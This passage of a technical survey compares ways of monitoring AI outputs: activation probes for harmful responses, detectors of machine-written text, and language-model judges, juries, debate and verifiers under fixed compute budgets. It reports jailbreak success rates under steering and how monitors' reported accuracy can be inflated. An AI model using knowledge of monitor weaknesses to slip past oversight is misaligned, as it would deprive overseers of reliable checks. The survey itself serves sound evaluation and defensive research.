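If a summary took the best probe result on each axis, probes would have an AUROC of 0.982, catch 91.3% of harmful responses during generation with 1.7% false alarms, and need only 10,200 FLOPs. No single probe does all this, because the figures come from the mean, rolling and last-token probes. The summary would also give probes four chances to do well on each axis, compared with two for text monitors. Guan and colleagues instead recommend the rolling probe as the best overall balance, although they chose it after seeing the test results. Its AUROC is 0.011 lower than the mean probe's.

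The same study has a clearer example in its experiments on steering, which changes a model's activations during generation to prevent harmful answers. On Llama-3.1-8B, steering at layer 8 reduced one jailbreak's success rate to 7.7%, and steering at layer 16 reduced it to 15.3%. After further training on harmless data, the success rates were 71.2% at layer 8 and 9.9% at layer 16. A table that used the best layer for each column would report 7.7% before the extra training and 9.9% after it, but neither layer achieves both.

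Separate configurations are reasonable if the operator can tell which one applies to each input. *PGuard* (2026), a monitor for models that handle text and images, sets different thresholds for prompts and responses, and for inputs with and without images. The operator can always tell these cases apart. Someone checking a suspicious essay usually can't tell which language model wrote it, so evaluating a detector with a different threshold for each possible author relies on information that would be unavailable in use.

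An operator can also run both the mean and rolling probes, since together they need fewer than 7 million FLOPs. If the rolling probe monitors generation and the mean probe checks the finished response, a 5% false-alarm budget has to cover both. Thresholds that actually give 2.5% each would keep the total within 5%, but each probe would then catch fewer harmful responses than its column of the table shows.

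Cost and earliness figures should likewise come from the same configuration. *PGuard* can save computation by scoring only once every few tokens, but its analysis of early detection uses scores at every token. Combining that saving with those detection times would describe a system whose earliness the study didn't test.

### Rankings of text detectors by metric and domain

In *A Measurement Perspective on Benchmarking LLM-Generated Text Detectors using Item Response Theory*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared 14 detectors on 32,000 texts, half of them human-written. *DetectGPT* ranked first on AUROC, at 0.742, but last on F1, at 0.626. LogRank, which scores a text by how highly a language model ranks each word, was fourth on AUROC and first on F1, at 0.703.

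Differences in false alarm rates explain much of this reversal. Because the two classes are the same size, the error rates can be calculated from F1 and accuracy. *DetectGPT* caught about 63% of machine texts and flagged 38% of human ones, while LogRank caught 81% and flagged 50%. F1 doesn't count human texts that are correctly cleared, so flagging more texts can raise it. A detector that flagged everything would have an F1 of 0.667 on this benchmark and rank above *DetectGPT*. On news articles and customer reviews, a RoBERTa classifier had the highest F1 scores, 0.666 and 0.669, even though its AUROC was below 0.5, which is worse than guessing.

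Rankings also changed with the kind of text. The Rank detector had the highest AUROC on scientific abstracts, at 0.876, but only 0.511 on customer reviews. *DetectGPT* was first on short stories and eighth on abstracts. These comparisons have their own budget problems, because Zhao and colleagues chose each threshold on the benchmark itself and didn't retrain the supervised detectors, the practice that Shen and colleagues objected to.

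*Beyond Easy Wins* (Ayoobi, Shahriar and Mukherjee, 2025) used a version of AUROC that gives more weight to low false positive rates (FPRs), halving the weight for every 5-point increase in FPR. On texts rephrased by Llama-3.1-8B, Binoculars scored higher than Fast-DetectGPT on ordinary AUROC (0.954 to 0.946), but Fast-DetectGPT scored higher on the weighted version (0.803 to 0.740).

Ayoobi and colleagues also measured stability. For each kind of text, they found the threshold with the largest gap between the true positive rate and the false positive rate (FPR), and recorded the FPR there. They then calculated how much that FPR varied across the kinds of text. On the same Llama texts, a trained detector called Radar had a higher AUROC than Rank, 0.798 against 0.763, but its FPR had a standard deviation of about 28 points, compared with 8 for Rank. When they multiplied weighted AUROC by a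 stability score, Rank scored much higher than Radar.

This stability measure can miss the failure that matters most to an operator, because it uses a new threshold for each kind of text. If all of a detector's scores rose by the same amount on a new kind of text, the best threshold would rise with them and the measured FPR would stay the same. But an operator who kept the old threshold could flag most human writers, as Shen and colleagues' RoBERTa did on unfamiliar subjects. A more direct test would set one threshold on familiar text and report the resulting FPR on every other kind.

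## At equal compute, is it better to use a larger judge, more calls or longer reasoning?

Letting a small judge reason before it answers is usually the best use of compute on tasks that need step-by-step checking, but reasoning adds little to the strongest models. Extra calls help most when they go to models that make different mistakes. A larger judge is often more accurate, though in one fact-checking study it did worse with a prompt developed on a smaller model.

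All three options fit the estimate of two FLOPs per parameter per token. A judge with P parameters that makes k calls needs about

FLOPs = 2P × k × (tokens read + tokens written)

A 9-billion-parameter judge that reads 1,000 tokens and writes a 10-token verdict needs about 18 trillion FLOPs. Three times that amount is enough for one call to a 27-billion-parameter judge, three calls to the smaller judge, or one call in which the smaller judge writes 2,020 tokens of reasoning before its verdict. These options are equal only in FLOPs. The three calls can run in parallel, but the reasoning takes much longer because the model writes one token at a time. Repeated calls with an identical prompt may also need less compute than the formula gives if the server reuses stored results.

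### What reasoning adds to a small judge

In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters as judges. They ran each model with and without its thinking mode, in which it writes out its reasoning before answering. The judges chose the better of two responses on RewardBench, a benchmark covering ordinary chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning problems. The researchers gave each judge every pair in both orders.

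The researchers also tried other ways of using extra compute with thinking turned off. The table gives the results for the 4-billion-parameter judge, averaged over the four categories. Without the extra compute, the judge was right 79.1% of the time.

| Addition | Gain in accuracy (points) | FLOPs as a multiple of the plain judge |
|---|---|---|
| Combining repeated calls | 0.9 | 3.00 |
| Seven worked examples | 4.5 | 8.16 |
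| A written rubric | 4.9 | 1.28 |
| A reference answer from Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.2 | 1.42 |
| Thinking | 10.5 | 1.82 |

Thinking gave the largest gain and used less than a quarter as much compute as the worked examples. The figure for reference answers probably leaves out the compute Claude used in writing them, because Anthropic doesn't publish the model's size.

In dollars, thinking loses most of its cost advantage over the seven examples, though it still gives more accuracy for the money. Suppose the plain judge reads 1,000 tokens and writes 10. Thinking adds about 830 output tokens, and the examples add about 7,200 input tokens. At the Gemini 2.5 Flash prices assumed in *MARS*, where an output token costs about eight times as much as an input token, thinking raises the cost 7.4-fold and the examples raise it 7.7-fold. Because the examples are the same in every call, a discount for cached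 input would make them less expensive than thinking.

Jayarao and colleagues' results also allow a rough comparison between reasoning and judge size. This table assumes that compute is proportional to the number of parameters and sets the smallest judge's compute to 1.

| Judge | Compute | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 1 | 51.9% |
| 0.6 billion, thinking | 2.2 | 62.0% |
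| 1.7 billion | 2.8 | 67.6% |
| 1.7 billion, thinking | 5.1 | 77.9% |
| 4 billion | 6.7 | 79.1% |
| 4 billion, thinking | 12 | 89.7% |

Every step up in compute raised accuracy, so all six judges are on the Pareto front. The 1.7-billion-parameter judge with thinking came within 1.2 points of the plain 4-billion-parameter judge with about three quarters of the compute. Substituting thinking for size worked less well with the smallest judge, because reasoning can't make up for a model that is too weak for the task. With thinking, it used 78% of the plain 1.7-billion-parameter judge's compute but was 5.6 points less accurate, and it scored below 50% on difficult chat and on safety.

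### Tasks and models where reasoning adds little

On safety, the 4-billion-parameter judge scored 95.3% with a rubric and 87.7% with thinking. Jayarao and colleagues suggest that safety judgements depend on a specific policy, which the judge has to infer unless it is given in a rubric. They wrote a separate rubric for each subset of the benchmark, so the rubric judge also benefited from extra tuning effort and from information about the type of item.

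Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a similar split between tasks in *Reasoning Is Not Free*. They ran Qwen3 judges with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on RewardBench and two other benchmarks, and measured compute in tokens. Reasoning helped most on mathematics and coding. It helped little on safety and knowledge questions, and sometimes lowered accuracy. From individual cases, they concluded that reasoning helps when a judge has to verify intermediate steps, is redundant when the better response is obvious, and can do harm by bringing in irrelevant considerations.

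Zhang and colleagues also measured how much a judge could gain if, whenever its answers with and without reasoning disagreed, it used the correct one. This gain was smaller for larger judges, because they were already more accurate without reasoning. In Jayarao and colleagues' tests, the average gain from thinking did not shrink with model size. It was 10.1, 10.3 and 10.5 points for the three sizes, though even their largest model is small.

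Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, tested much larger models in *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026). It asked 16 commercial models to rate the severity of failures in 2,904 records of AI coding sessions from 1 to 10. It compared the ratings with reference scores using Spearman correlation, which measures how similarly two sets of scores rank the same items and equals 1 for identical rankings. Turning on thinking raised the correlation by 0.06 to 0.09 for small models but hardly changed it for the strongest ones. Claude Opus 4.8's correlation rose by 0.012, and GPT-5.5's did not improve significantly. GPT-5.5's average error fell by only 0.05 points, at an extra cost of $0.10 per rating.

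Apollo offers a possible explanation. Its prompt required a detailed, structured rationale with every score, so the models had to reason in their visible output even with thinking turned off. The experiment therefore shows that strong models gain little from reasoning beyond that rationale, and they might do worse if they gave a score without one.

### Ten tokens or eight thousand

*SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested how well 16 small judges could tell whether a student model's answer was correct, with a limit of either 10 or 8,192 output tokens. The 10-token limit required a bare verdict. Three of the models always reason at length and can't reach a verdict within that limit, which leaves 13 for the comparison. The table shows results for five of those 13, averaged over eight benchmarks.

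| Judge | Accuracy, 10 tokens | Accuracy, up to 8,192 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4, 14 billion parameters | 89.6% | 87.2% |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 89.5% | 87.9% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 87.6% | 87.8% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 77.5% | 86.6% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 43.2% | 65.5% |

Whether reasoning helped depended on the subject, which the averages don't show. On mathematics, the short verdict was better for eight of the 13 judges, typically by 2 to 7 points on the benchmarks where it helped. On general tasks, such as working out what a pronoun refers to, reasoning was better for eight of the 13. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 gained 23 points from reasoning on one such benchmark.

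This seems to contradict Zhang and colleagues, who found that reasoning helps most on mathematics. The results probably differ because Laddha and colleagues gave their judges the correct answer, and checking whether two numbers match can take much less reasoning than finding an error in an unfamiliar solution. The two limits also came with different prompts. The prompt for the short limit instructed the judge to look only at the final answer, which may explain part of that limit's advantage on mathematics.

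When Qwen3 judges had a reference answer, using a larger model was a better use of compute than adding reasoning. Adding reasoning to the 4-billion-parameter judge gained 0.25 points, while switching to the 8-billion-parameter model with a 10-token verdict gained 1.4. If a judge reads 1,000 tokens, the two changes use the same compute when the reasoning is about 1,000 tokens long.

A reasoning model did best at open-ended grading. When models scored conversations on a five-point scale, Phi-4-Reasoning, a version of Phi-4 trained to reason at length, ranked first, and its scores had a correlation of 0.57 with those of much larger models. Phi-4 ranked ninth, with a correlation of 0.21, although it was the most accurate at judging whether answers were correct.

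The benefit of reasoning depends heavily on the task, so an operator can save compute by having the judge reason only on some items. Zhang and colleagues built a router that selects those items to maximise accuracy under a cap on average compute. During training, it gives extra weight to items that it gets wrong or that use many tokens, so that it stays accurate and under the cap when the mix of items changes.

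The figures for Jayarao and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter judge suggest how much compute such a rule could save. Thinking on every item gave 89.7% accuracy at 1.82 times the plain judge's compute. Thinking only on difficult chat and reasoning problems would give 88.5% at 1.58 times. Also using the rubric on safety items would raise accuracy to 91.3% at 1.65 times, a better result than thinking on every item, with less compute. These estimates are optimistic because they rely on test results to pick the best option for each category and assume that the operator knows each item's category.

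### When a larger judge does worse

Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) compared model size, repetition and a procedure with several roles on the same 300 claims in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* Each judge received a claim and a packet of usually eight passages, some containing evidence about the claim and others written for different claims. It had to classify the evidence as supporting the claim, refuting it, conflicting or insufficient. All models ran with reasoning turned off.

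| Procedure | Correct (of 300) | Tokens per claim | Seconds per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| One call, 9-billion-parameter Qwen | 186 | 3,754 | 46 |
| One call, 27-billion-parameter Qwen | 156 | 3,824 | 123 |
| Majority of five calls, 9 billion | 196 | 18,678 | 192 |
| Several roles, 9 billion | 164 | 17,244 | 111 |
| One call, corrected by the several roles, 9 billion | 195 | about 21,000 | 157 |

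The larger Qwen scored 10 points lower than the smaller one while using almost three times the compute. It answered that the evidence was insufficient on 151 claims, compared with 93 for the smaller model. When it gave a definite verdict, it was right 81% of the time, compared with 75% for the smaller model.

One claim named two men who were sentenced to eight months in jail for throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence packet included the crime and the sentence but not the men's names. The smaller judge accepted the claim, as the human annotators had, while the larger judge answered that the evidence was insufficient. The prompt required evidence for the whole claim, so the larger judge arguably followed it more closely.

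Pavlíček and colleagues had developed that prompt for the 9-billion-parameter model in earlier work and did not tune one for the larger model. Salinas and colleagues' search had already shown that small and large judges work best with different prompts. The fact-checking result is therefore good evidence against switching to a larger judge without retuning the prompt, but weak evidence that the larger model is a worse judge.

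The mix of claims also affected the size of the gap. Most of the points the larger judge lost were on supported claims, which made up 35% of the test set but only about a fifth of each of two samples in the researchers' earlier experiment. With the mix in those samples, the same error rates would give a gap of 4.5 to 6 points. The larger judge's caution helped when the researchers removed the real evidence and left only unrelated passages. It then gave a definite verdict on 21 claims, compared with 43 for the smaller judge.

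Size mattered in a different way in Looram, Nuzzi and colleagues' *AsymmetryZero* (2026), which compared two juries of five judges each. The compact jury used models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and the frontier jury used open-weight models with at least 70 billion. Each jury decided by majority vote whether AI agents' work met expert-written criteria, mostly for scientific and technical tasks.

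The compact jury cost $0.0019 per criterion and the frontier jury $0.064, a saving of 97%, although the figure in the paper's abstract is closer to 95%. The frontier jury used only 2.5 times as many tokens, so most of the saving came from the compact jury's price per token, which was about 13 times lower. The two juries reached the same decision on 84% of criteria. The compact jury split three to two on 31% of criteria, compared with 9% for the frontier jury. Looram and colleagues conclude that the juries are not "decision-equivalent".

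Most of these disagreements did not affect the final scores, since 70–87% of tasks received the same score from both juries. Both juries ranked the four agents in the same order, but the leading agent was 15.5 points ahead of the next with the frontier jury and only 5.9 points ahead with the compact jury. The study had no human judgements, so it can't show which jury was right when they differed.

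An operator could run the compact jury on every criterion and the frontier jury only on the 31% where the compact jury splits three to two. This would cost about $0.022 per criterion, a third of the frontier jury's price. Looram and colleagues suggest escalating when a jury splits, but they did not measure how much agreement this would recover.

### More calls to one judge or to several

Taking the majority of five calls raised the accuracy of the 9-billion-parameter judge in the fact-checking study only from 62% to 65%. With two possible answers and independent errors, the majority would be right about 72% of the time. Changing the order of the passages for each call did not make the errors independent. All five calls gave the same verdict on 200 of the 300 claims, so voting could not correct any errors among those.

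Averaging scores from different models can remove errors that remain when the same model is called repeatedly. Suppose the right severity for a coding failure is 6, and two judges rate it 7 and 5 on average. More calls to the first judge bring the average closer to 7, but averaging one call to each gives about 6. Apollo found that averaging different models beat repeated calls to one model. For small models, sending the second call to a different model was better than calling the same one again in almost all cases.

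Apollo also reports that averaging two inexpensive models often beats one run of an expensive model. The inexpensive pair it recommends, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Nano, costs $0.044 per rating, while Claude Opus 4.8 costs $0.42. Adding GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to Opus raised the correlation with the reference scores only from 0.90 to 0.92, for about twice the price. Apollo chose its best combinations on the same data it used to score them, so even this small gain may be overstated.

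The value of another judge depends on how closely its errors follow those of the judges already in use. If k judges have errors with the same variance σ² and each pair has correlation r, the variance of their average error is

σ² × (1 + (k − 1) × r) / k

If the judges' errors are independent, r is 0 and using two judges halves the variance. The highest correlation Apollo measured between two Claude models' errors was 0.78. At that correlation, using two judges reduces the variance by 11%, using three reduces it by 15%, and no number of judges can reduce it by more than 22%.

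Apollo's best combinations all mixed models from different companies, but models from different companies can still make similar errors. Pavlíček and colleagues measured error consistency, which is 0 if two judges' mistakes coincide only as often as expected from their accuracies and 1 if they always coincide. Error consistency was 0.78 between the 27-billion-parameter Qwen and a 31-billion-parameter Gemma from Google, but only 0.52 between the two sizes of Qwen. Testers can measure this on a few hundred labelled items before they pay for a second judge.

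Another weakness of Apollo's result is that its reference scores come from a pipeline of several language models. Averaging judges from several companies resembles that pipeline, which may have helped the combinations score well. Apollo's staff agreed with the pipeline in 99 of the 100 cases they reviewed by hand, which limits how wrong it can be. In Laddha and colleagues' study, which had correct answers to check against, three-model juries added only 0.06 points to judges that were already near 89%.

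### Spending calls on noisy items

Repeated calls are most useful on items where the judge's score varies from call to call. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (Saha, Wagde and Kveton, 2026) gives an algorithm for dividing a fixed number of calls among items to minimise the largest error in any item's average score.

An item whose scores have variance σᵢ² has an average with variance σᵢ²/nᵢ after nᵢ calls. The algorithm always gives the next call to the item where this figure is highest, so the figures end up nearly equal. Each item then receives a share of the B calls in proportion to its variance:

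nᵢ ≈ B × σᵢ² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + … + σ_K²)

Suppose an operator has 100 calls to divide among ten items, and the judge's scores have a variance of 0.25 on nine of them and 4 on the tenth. If each item gets ten calls, the noisy item's average has a standard error of √(4/10) = 0.63. The algorithm gives 64 calls to the noisy item and four to each of the others, so all ten averages have a standard error of 0.25. An equal split would need 640 calls to reduce the noisy item's standard error to 0.25.

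Nobody knows the variances in advance, so the full algorithm, ROBIN-HOOD, first estimates them by calling the judge a few times on every item. It then uses a cautious upper estimate of each variance, because a few scores can be similar by chance and make the variance seem too low. On real ratings of chatbot answers and summaries, Saha and colleagues report that ROBIN-HOOD matched the worst-case error of the closest practical alternative with almost half as many calls.

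The method reduces only random variation. It treats the judge's long-run average as the true score, so if a judge consistently overrates an item, more calls only make the estimate of that inflated score more precise. The budget is also measured in calls rather than tokens, so if noisy items tend to be long, the saving in compute will be smaller than the saving in calls.

### Does giving the calls different roles help?

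In Pavlíček and colleagues' Tribunal procedure, one call to the model proposes quotations that support or refute the claim, and another looks for counter-evidence. An auditor then reads each quotation without being told what it is supposed to show. Ordinary software checks that the quotations are genuine and derives a verdict from those where the auditor's reading matches the proposal. If no quotation passes both checks, the Tribunal abstains.

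On its own, the Tribunal was right on 164 claims, compared with 186 for a single call, because it abstained on 132. When the Tribunal reached a verdict and that verdict replaced the single judge's, the total rose from 186 to 195, almost the same as the 196 for five plain calls. Both gains are about 3 percentage points, and the study could not distinguish them.

Which method is more efficient depends on whether we count tokens or time. The combination of judge and Tribunal used about 12% more tokens than the five calls but took 18% less time, because its calls were shorter. It also recorded the quotations behind each verdict, which a vote doesn't do. That record may be unreliable, since the Tribunal sometimes based its verdicts on unrelated passages. When the real evidence was removed, it still reached verdicts from such passages on 38 claims.

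Giving the auditor a larger model brought no measurable benefit, but the choice of auditor affected outcomes more than the choice of models that proposed quotations. Two Tribunals with the same auditor but different proposers reached the same outcome on 85–95% of claims, compared with 72–75% for Tribunals with the same proposers but auditors of different sizes. An operator should therefore choose the auditor by how it behaves as a judge on similar evidence.

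In debate, a more common arrangement, several copies of a model read each other's answers and revise their own. Laddha and colleagues had three judges critique each other for up to five rounds, and accuracy fell in every configuration they tested.

### Why equal calls are not equal compute

*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) compared debate with majority voting on 23 open-weight models, using nine calls for each. The debate had three agents and three rounds, and the vote used nine separate calls to the same model. The agents answered questions rather than judging answers, but the budgeting problem is the same. Over four tasks, a single call averaged 80.4%, debate 84.4% and the vote 84.8%. Debate was indistinguishable from the vote on three tasks and 2.3 points worse on the fourth, a test of common sense.

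Debate and voting generated almost the same number of tokens (a ratio of 1.06), but debate processed 3.4 times as many tokens in total and took 1.6 times as long because the agents had to keep rereading the discussion.

A small example gives the same ratio. Suppose the question has 100 tokens and each answer has 400. In the second round, each agent reads the question and the three first-round answers. In the third, it reads the question and all six earlier answers.

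| Round | Each agent reads | Each agent writes | Total for three agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 400 | 1,500 |
| 2 | 100 + 3 × 400 = 1,300 | 400 | 5,100 |
| 3 | 100 + 6 × 400 = 2,500 | 400 | 8,700 |
| All | | | 15,300 |

Nine separate calls, each reading 100 tokens and writing 400, use 4,500 tokens in total. The debate uses 15,300 tokens, 3.4 times as many, which would be enough for 30 separate votes.

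Other units give other ratios for the same debate:

| Unit | Debate | Nine separate calls | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls | 9 | 9 | 1.0 |
| Tokens written | 3,600 | 3,600 | 1.0 |
| Price, at the rates assumed in *MARS* | $0.0125 | $0.0093 | 1.3 |
| Tokens processed, reusing stored results | 8,500 | 3,700 | 2.3 |
| Tokens processed, without reuse | 15,300 | 4,500 | 3.4 |

These budgets would count as equal in a study that matches calls or written tokens. If debate beat the vote by a point or two in such a study, the extra reading could be the reason, and a vote with more calls might close the gap. Ferreira and colleagues' result is stronger because debate failed to win even with this advantage.

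For judges, matching the number of calls can come much closer to matching compute, because a judge often reads a long document and writes a short verdict. If the input has 3,000 tokens and each answer has 300, the same debate uses only 1.27 times as many tokens as nine separate calls. Caching would widen the gap again, because the nine separate calls could reuse a single pass over the document.

Fewer rounds would make debate less wasteful. In Ferreira and colleagues' test with mixed teams of models, average accuracy was 84.6% after one round, 87.2% after two and 87.4% after three. In the example above, stopping after the second round would use 43% of the tokens.

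Pavlíček and colleagues summarise two other comparisons that measured compute in different units and reached different conclusions. Tran and Kiela (2026) gave every system the same cap on reasoning tokens. On questions that require combining several facts, a single call matched or beat the best of five multi-agent designs, unless much of the input was corrupted. Wunderlich and colleagues (2026) estimated compute from running time and found debate 1.3 points ahead of voting, which is within the margin of error. The tasks and models also differed, so the choice of unit may not fully explain the different conclusions. Wunderlich and colleagues also found that a single call to a 70-billion-parameter model beat every arrangement of an 8-billion-parameter model from the same family, which is the opposite of the fact-checking result on size.

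Hidden limits can also make a comparison at equal budgets unfair. In one comparison, Ferreira and colleagues first found that debate scored 1.8 points below voting. This was because long discussions had filled some models' context windows, the maximum amount of text they can process at once. Those models had no room left to answer, and their empty responses were marked wrong. With larger windows, the gap fell to 0.06 points.

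On a set of difficult science questions, a different limit favoured debate, which appeared to lead voting by 3.2 points, although the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers' software should have allowed reasoning models 40,960 tokens per answer, but it did not recognise some of these models and limited them to 4,096. Debate's lead disappeared when the researchers corrected the limit.

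## Is a judge worth its compute compared with drawing more answers?

If a model can attempt a problem many times, an operator can spend compute on more attempts or on a judge that picks the best one. On problems with a short final answer, a judge that writes out its reasoning is usually worth less than the extra attempts, until more attempts stop helping. A small model that outputs only a score takes so little compute that it is usually worth adding. Neither result applies to finished work, such as a submitted essay or proof, where the operator can't draw another answer.

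Researchers call a judge in this role a verifier. A generative verifier writes out its reasoning about an answer before giving a verdict, and an operator can run it several times on the same answer and average the verdicts. A discriminative verifier reads the answer once and outputs a score. The usual baseline is self-consistency, which needs no verifier. The model solves the problem several times, and the operator takes the most common answer.

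### Dividing one budget

If generating an answer costs g and each check costs c, then N answers with k checks each cost N × (g + k × c). With a budget of 64 units and answers that cost 1 unit each, the operator can afford:

| Method | Cost per check | Checks per answer | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote only | none | 0 | 64 |
| Discriminative verifier | 0.02 | 1 | 62 |
| Generative verifier | 1 | 1 | 32 |
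| Generative verifier, repeated | 1 | 9 | 6 |

A verifier that uses as much compute to check an answer as it takes to generate one must therefore beat the vote with half as many answers to choose from. *NOVA* (2026) derives the same formula. It also notes that when a system checks only some of its answers, no single split of compute between generating and checking is always best, because the best split depends on how well the system ranks the answers beforehand.

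### When do written checks pay off?

Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, measured the trade-off between drawing more answers and checking them, using one model as both solver and verifier. If a check is λ times as long as an answer, drawing S answers and checking each one V times takes S(1 + λV) times the compute of a single unchecked answer. They set λ to 2 for their fine-tuned verifiers, so an answer with 32 checks takes 65 times as much compute as an unchecked one.

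Earlier studies had matched the number of answers and ignored the checks. By that measure, a verifier making 32 checks matched the vote on MATH, a set of competition problems, with a quarter as many answers. Once the checks are counted, those answers cost 65/4, or about 16 times as much. When Singhi and colleagues also tried smaller numbers of checks, the verifier first matched the vote at 8 times its compute. They found the same pattern with other models and tasks:

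| Solver and verifier | Problems | Compute needed to match the vote | Gain over the vote | Compute needed for that gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion, fine-tuned verifier | MATH | 8× | 3.8% | 128× |
| Llama, 8 billion, fine-tuned verifier | AIME 2024 | 16× | nearly double | 256× |
| Qwen, 7 billion, fine-tuned verifier | MATH | 64× | 5.4% | 512× |
| Llama, 70 billion, prompted verifier | MATH | 4× | 1.7% | 64× |
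| Llama, 70 billion, prompted verifier | GPQA (science) | not reported | 2.5% | 256× |
| QwQ, 32 billion, prompted verifier | AIME 2025 | 4× | 2.5% | 16× |

Generative verification outperforms voting at large budgets because voting stops improving, at about 128 answers on MATH. A verifier can pick out a correct answer that the model rarely produces, which extra votes can't do, so the gains were largest on hard problems, such as those from AIME, an American mathematics competition. The smaller gains are uncertain, since the GPQA test had only 64 questions and a 2.5% gain there is fewer than two questions.

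A verifier helps little when most attempts are already right. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) compares a verifier with voting at equal numbers of attempts. On the arithmetic puzzle Countdown, the verifier cut the selection error from 24.7% to 3.1%. On school word problems where the majority was already correct, it did slightly worse than the vote.

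For operators with enough compute for generative verification, Singhi and colleagues estimated how to divide the budget C between drawing answers and checking them. The best number of answers grew as C^0.57 and the best number of checks per answer as C^0.39. With 100 times the compute, an operator should therefore draw about 14 times as many answers and check each about six times as often.

### Adding a score to the vote

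Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, tested a verifier that needs much less compute. They replaced the part of a 1.5-billion-parameter model that predicts words with a small network that outputs a score. They trained the verifier on maths problems with answers from ten models, rewarding it for scoring each correct answer above each incorrect one. They gave it only the final solution, because including the solver's private reasoning made it less accurate.

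The solver was a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Montgomery and colleagues drew 128 answers to each problem from AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, and 64 to each question from GPQA and LiveBench Math. They compared voting with picking the highest-scoring answer, and with two hybrids that combine votes and scores. Weighted voting adds up the scores of all attempts that reached the same answer. Pessimistic verification averages them and subtracts a penalty for rare answers:

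value = average score − 0.5 × ln N / (n + 1)

N is the total number of attempts and n the number that reached this answer. In this invented example, eight attempts give three different answers:

| Answer | Scores | Total score | Pessimistic value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6 | 2.00 | 0.29 |
| 15 | 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 | 2.40 | 0.54 |
| 7 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.43 |

The vote picks 12, the highest single score picks 7, and both hybrids pick 15. These are the real results with 32 attempts per problem:

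| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveBench Math | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 67.0% | 51.9% | 62.1% | 56.9% |
| Vote | 83.4% | 66.6% | 67.0% | 63.5% |
| Highest score | 79.1% | 60.8% | 64.1% | 63.9% |
| Weighted voting | 85.6% | 68.8% | 67.5% | 65.0% |
| Pessimistic verification | 85.5% | 69.1% | 67.8% | 65.6% |

The verifier alone did worse than the vote on all three mathematics sets. With more attempts, some wrong answer is more likely to get a very high score. The hybrids beat the vote on every set. This comparison is almost matched on compute, because scoring added only 2% to the FLOPs, less than one more attempt would have added. Scoring added about 0.1% to the running time.

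### At which budget does the order change?

Montgomery and colleagues used Heimdall as the generative verifier for comparison. It is built from the same 32-billion-parameter model as the solver, and they combined its verdicts with the vote by a similar pessimistic rule. They counted the FLOPs for generating and checking answers, including attention. One Heimdall check takes about 1.5 times as much compute as an answer, so an answer with two checks takes about 4.1 units. The numbers of answers in this table follow from those figures.

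| Total FLOPs per problem | Answers with a score | Answers with two written checks | Result on AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10¹⁵ | about 8 | about 2 | Hybrid ahead by 6.1 points |
| 1 × 10¹⁶ | about 16 | about 4 | Hybrid ahead by 2.5 points |
| 2.2 × 10¹⁶ | about 34 | about 9 | Order changes |

Heimdall with two checks per answer was more accurate than the hybrids above 2.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs, or about 22.5 minutes on one H100 processor. With only one check per answer, it was less accurate than the hybrids at every number of answers tested, up to 128.

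The study's headline gain of 15.3 points comes from a comparison at an equal running time of 13.8 minutes. By the study's timings, that is enough to score 16 answers but only enough to generate one answer and check it twice with Heimdall, which leaves no other answer to choose. The hybrids never beat the plain vote by more than 5.1 points on AIME 2025, so at least 10 of the 15.3 points come from having more answers. At 15.7 minutes, enough for Heimdall to check four answers, the gain was only 2.8 points.

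The time limit may also put Heimdall at an unnecessary disadvantage. Two checks of a single answer took 552 seconds, while generating two answers together took 277, barely longer than generating one. The two checks seem to have run one after the other. Running them together could bring the total well below 13.8 minutes, although it wouldn't change the FLOP results.

Model size explains much of the difference in compute. Heimdall uses 76 times as many FLOPs as the scoring model, but it also has about 21 times as many parameters. A 32-billion-parameter discriminative verifier would use about 0.4 units of compute per answer, so a budget of 64 would allow 44 scored answers. The experiment therefore supports small scoring models over large generative ones, but it doesn't isolate the effect of writing out the reasoning.

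Tuning was also uneven. Montgomery and colleagues chose a penalty weight of 0.5 using their own verifier's scores and used it in all their main experiments, while Heimdall's developers had used 0.1. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so a lead of 2.5 points is less than one problem. The published error margins account for random variation in the solver's attempts, but not for the choice of problems.

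### How many checks should each answer get?

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives a formula that explains why the best use of compute shifts from answers to checks. Suppose a verifier accepts or rejects each answer and the system submits a random accepted one. If the solver is right with probability p, and the verifier accepts right answers at rate τ and wrong ones at rate f, the chance of submitting a right answer is

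success = (a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ), where a = τp and s = τp + f(1 − p)

When p = 0.3, τ = 0.9 and f = 0.2, the success rate is 27% with one answer, 58% with four and 66% with 16. Drawing more answers can't raise it further, because 34% of accepted answers are wrong. Halving f to 0.1 raises the limit to 79%, so an operator who already has 16 answers would gain more by improving the checking than by drawing more.

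Shared errors limit the benefit of repeated checks, as they do with juries. Iyengar used answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama and verdicts from eight language-model judges, and counted each judge call as one answer. On MATH-500, a third of the wrong answers passed at least six of the eight judges. Replacing a single call with a majority vote of nine raised the acceptance rate for wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%, and for right answers only from 93.1% to 95.5%. On GPQA, however, using nine calls made wrong answers less likely to pass, and success rose by 4.8 points with 64 answers.

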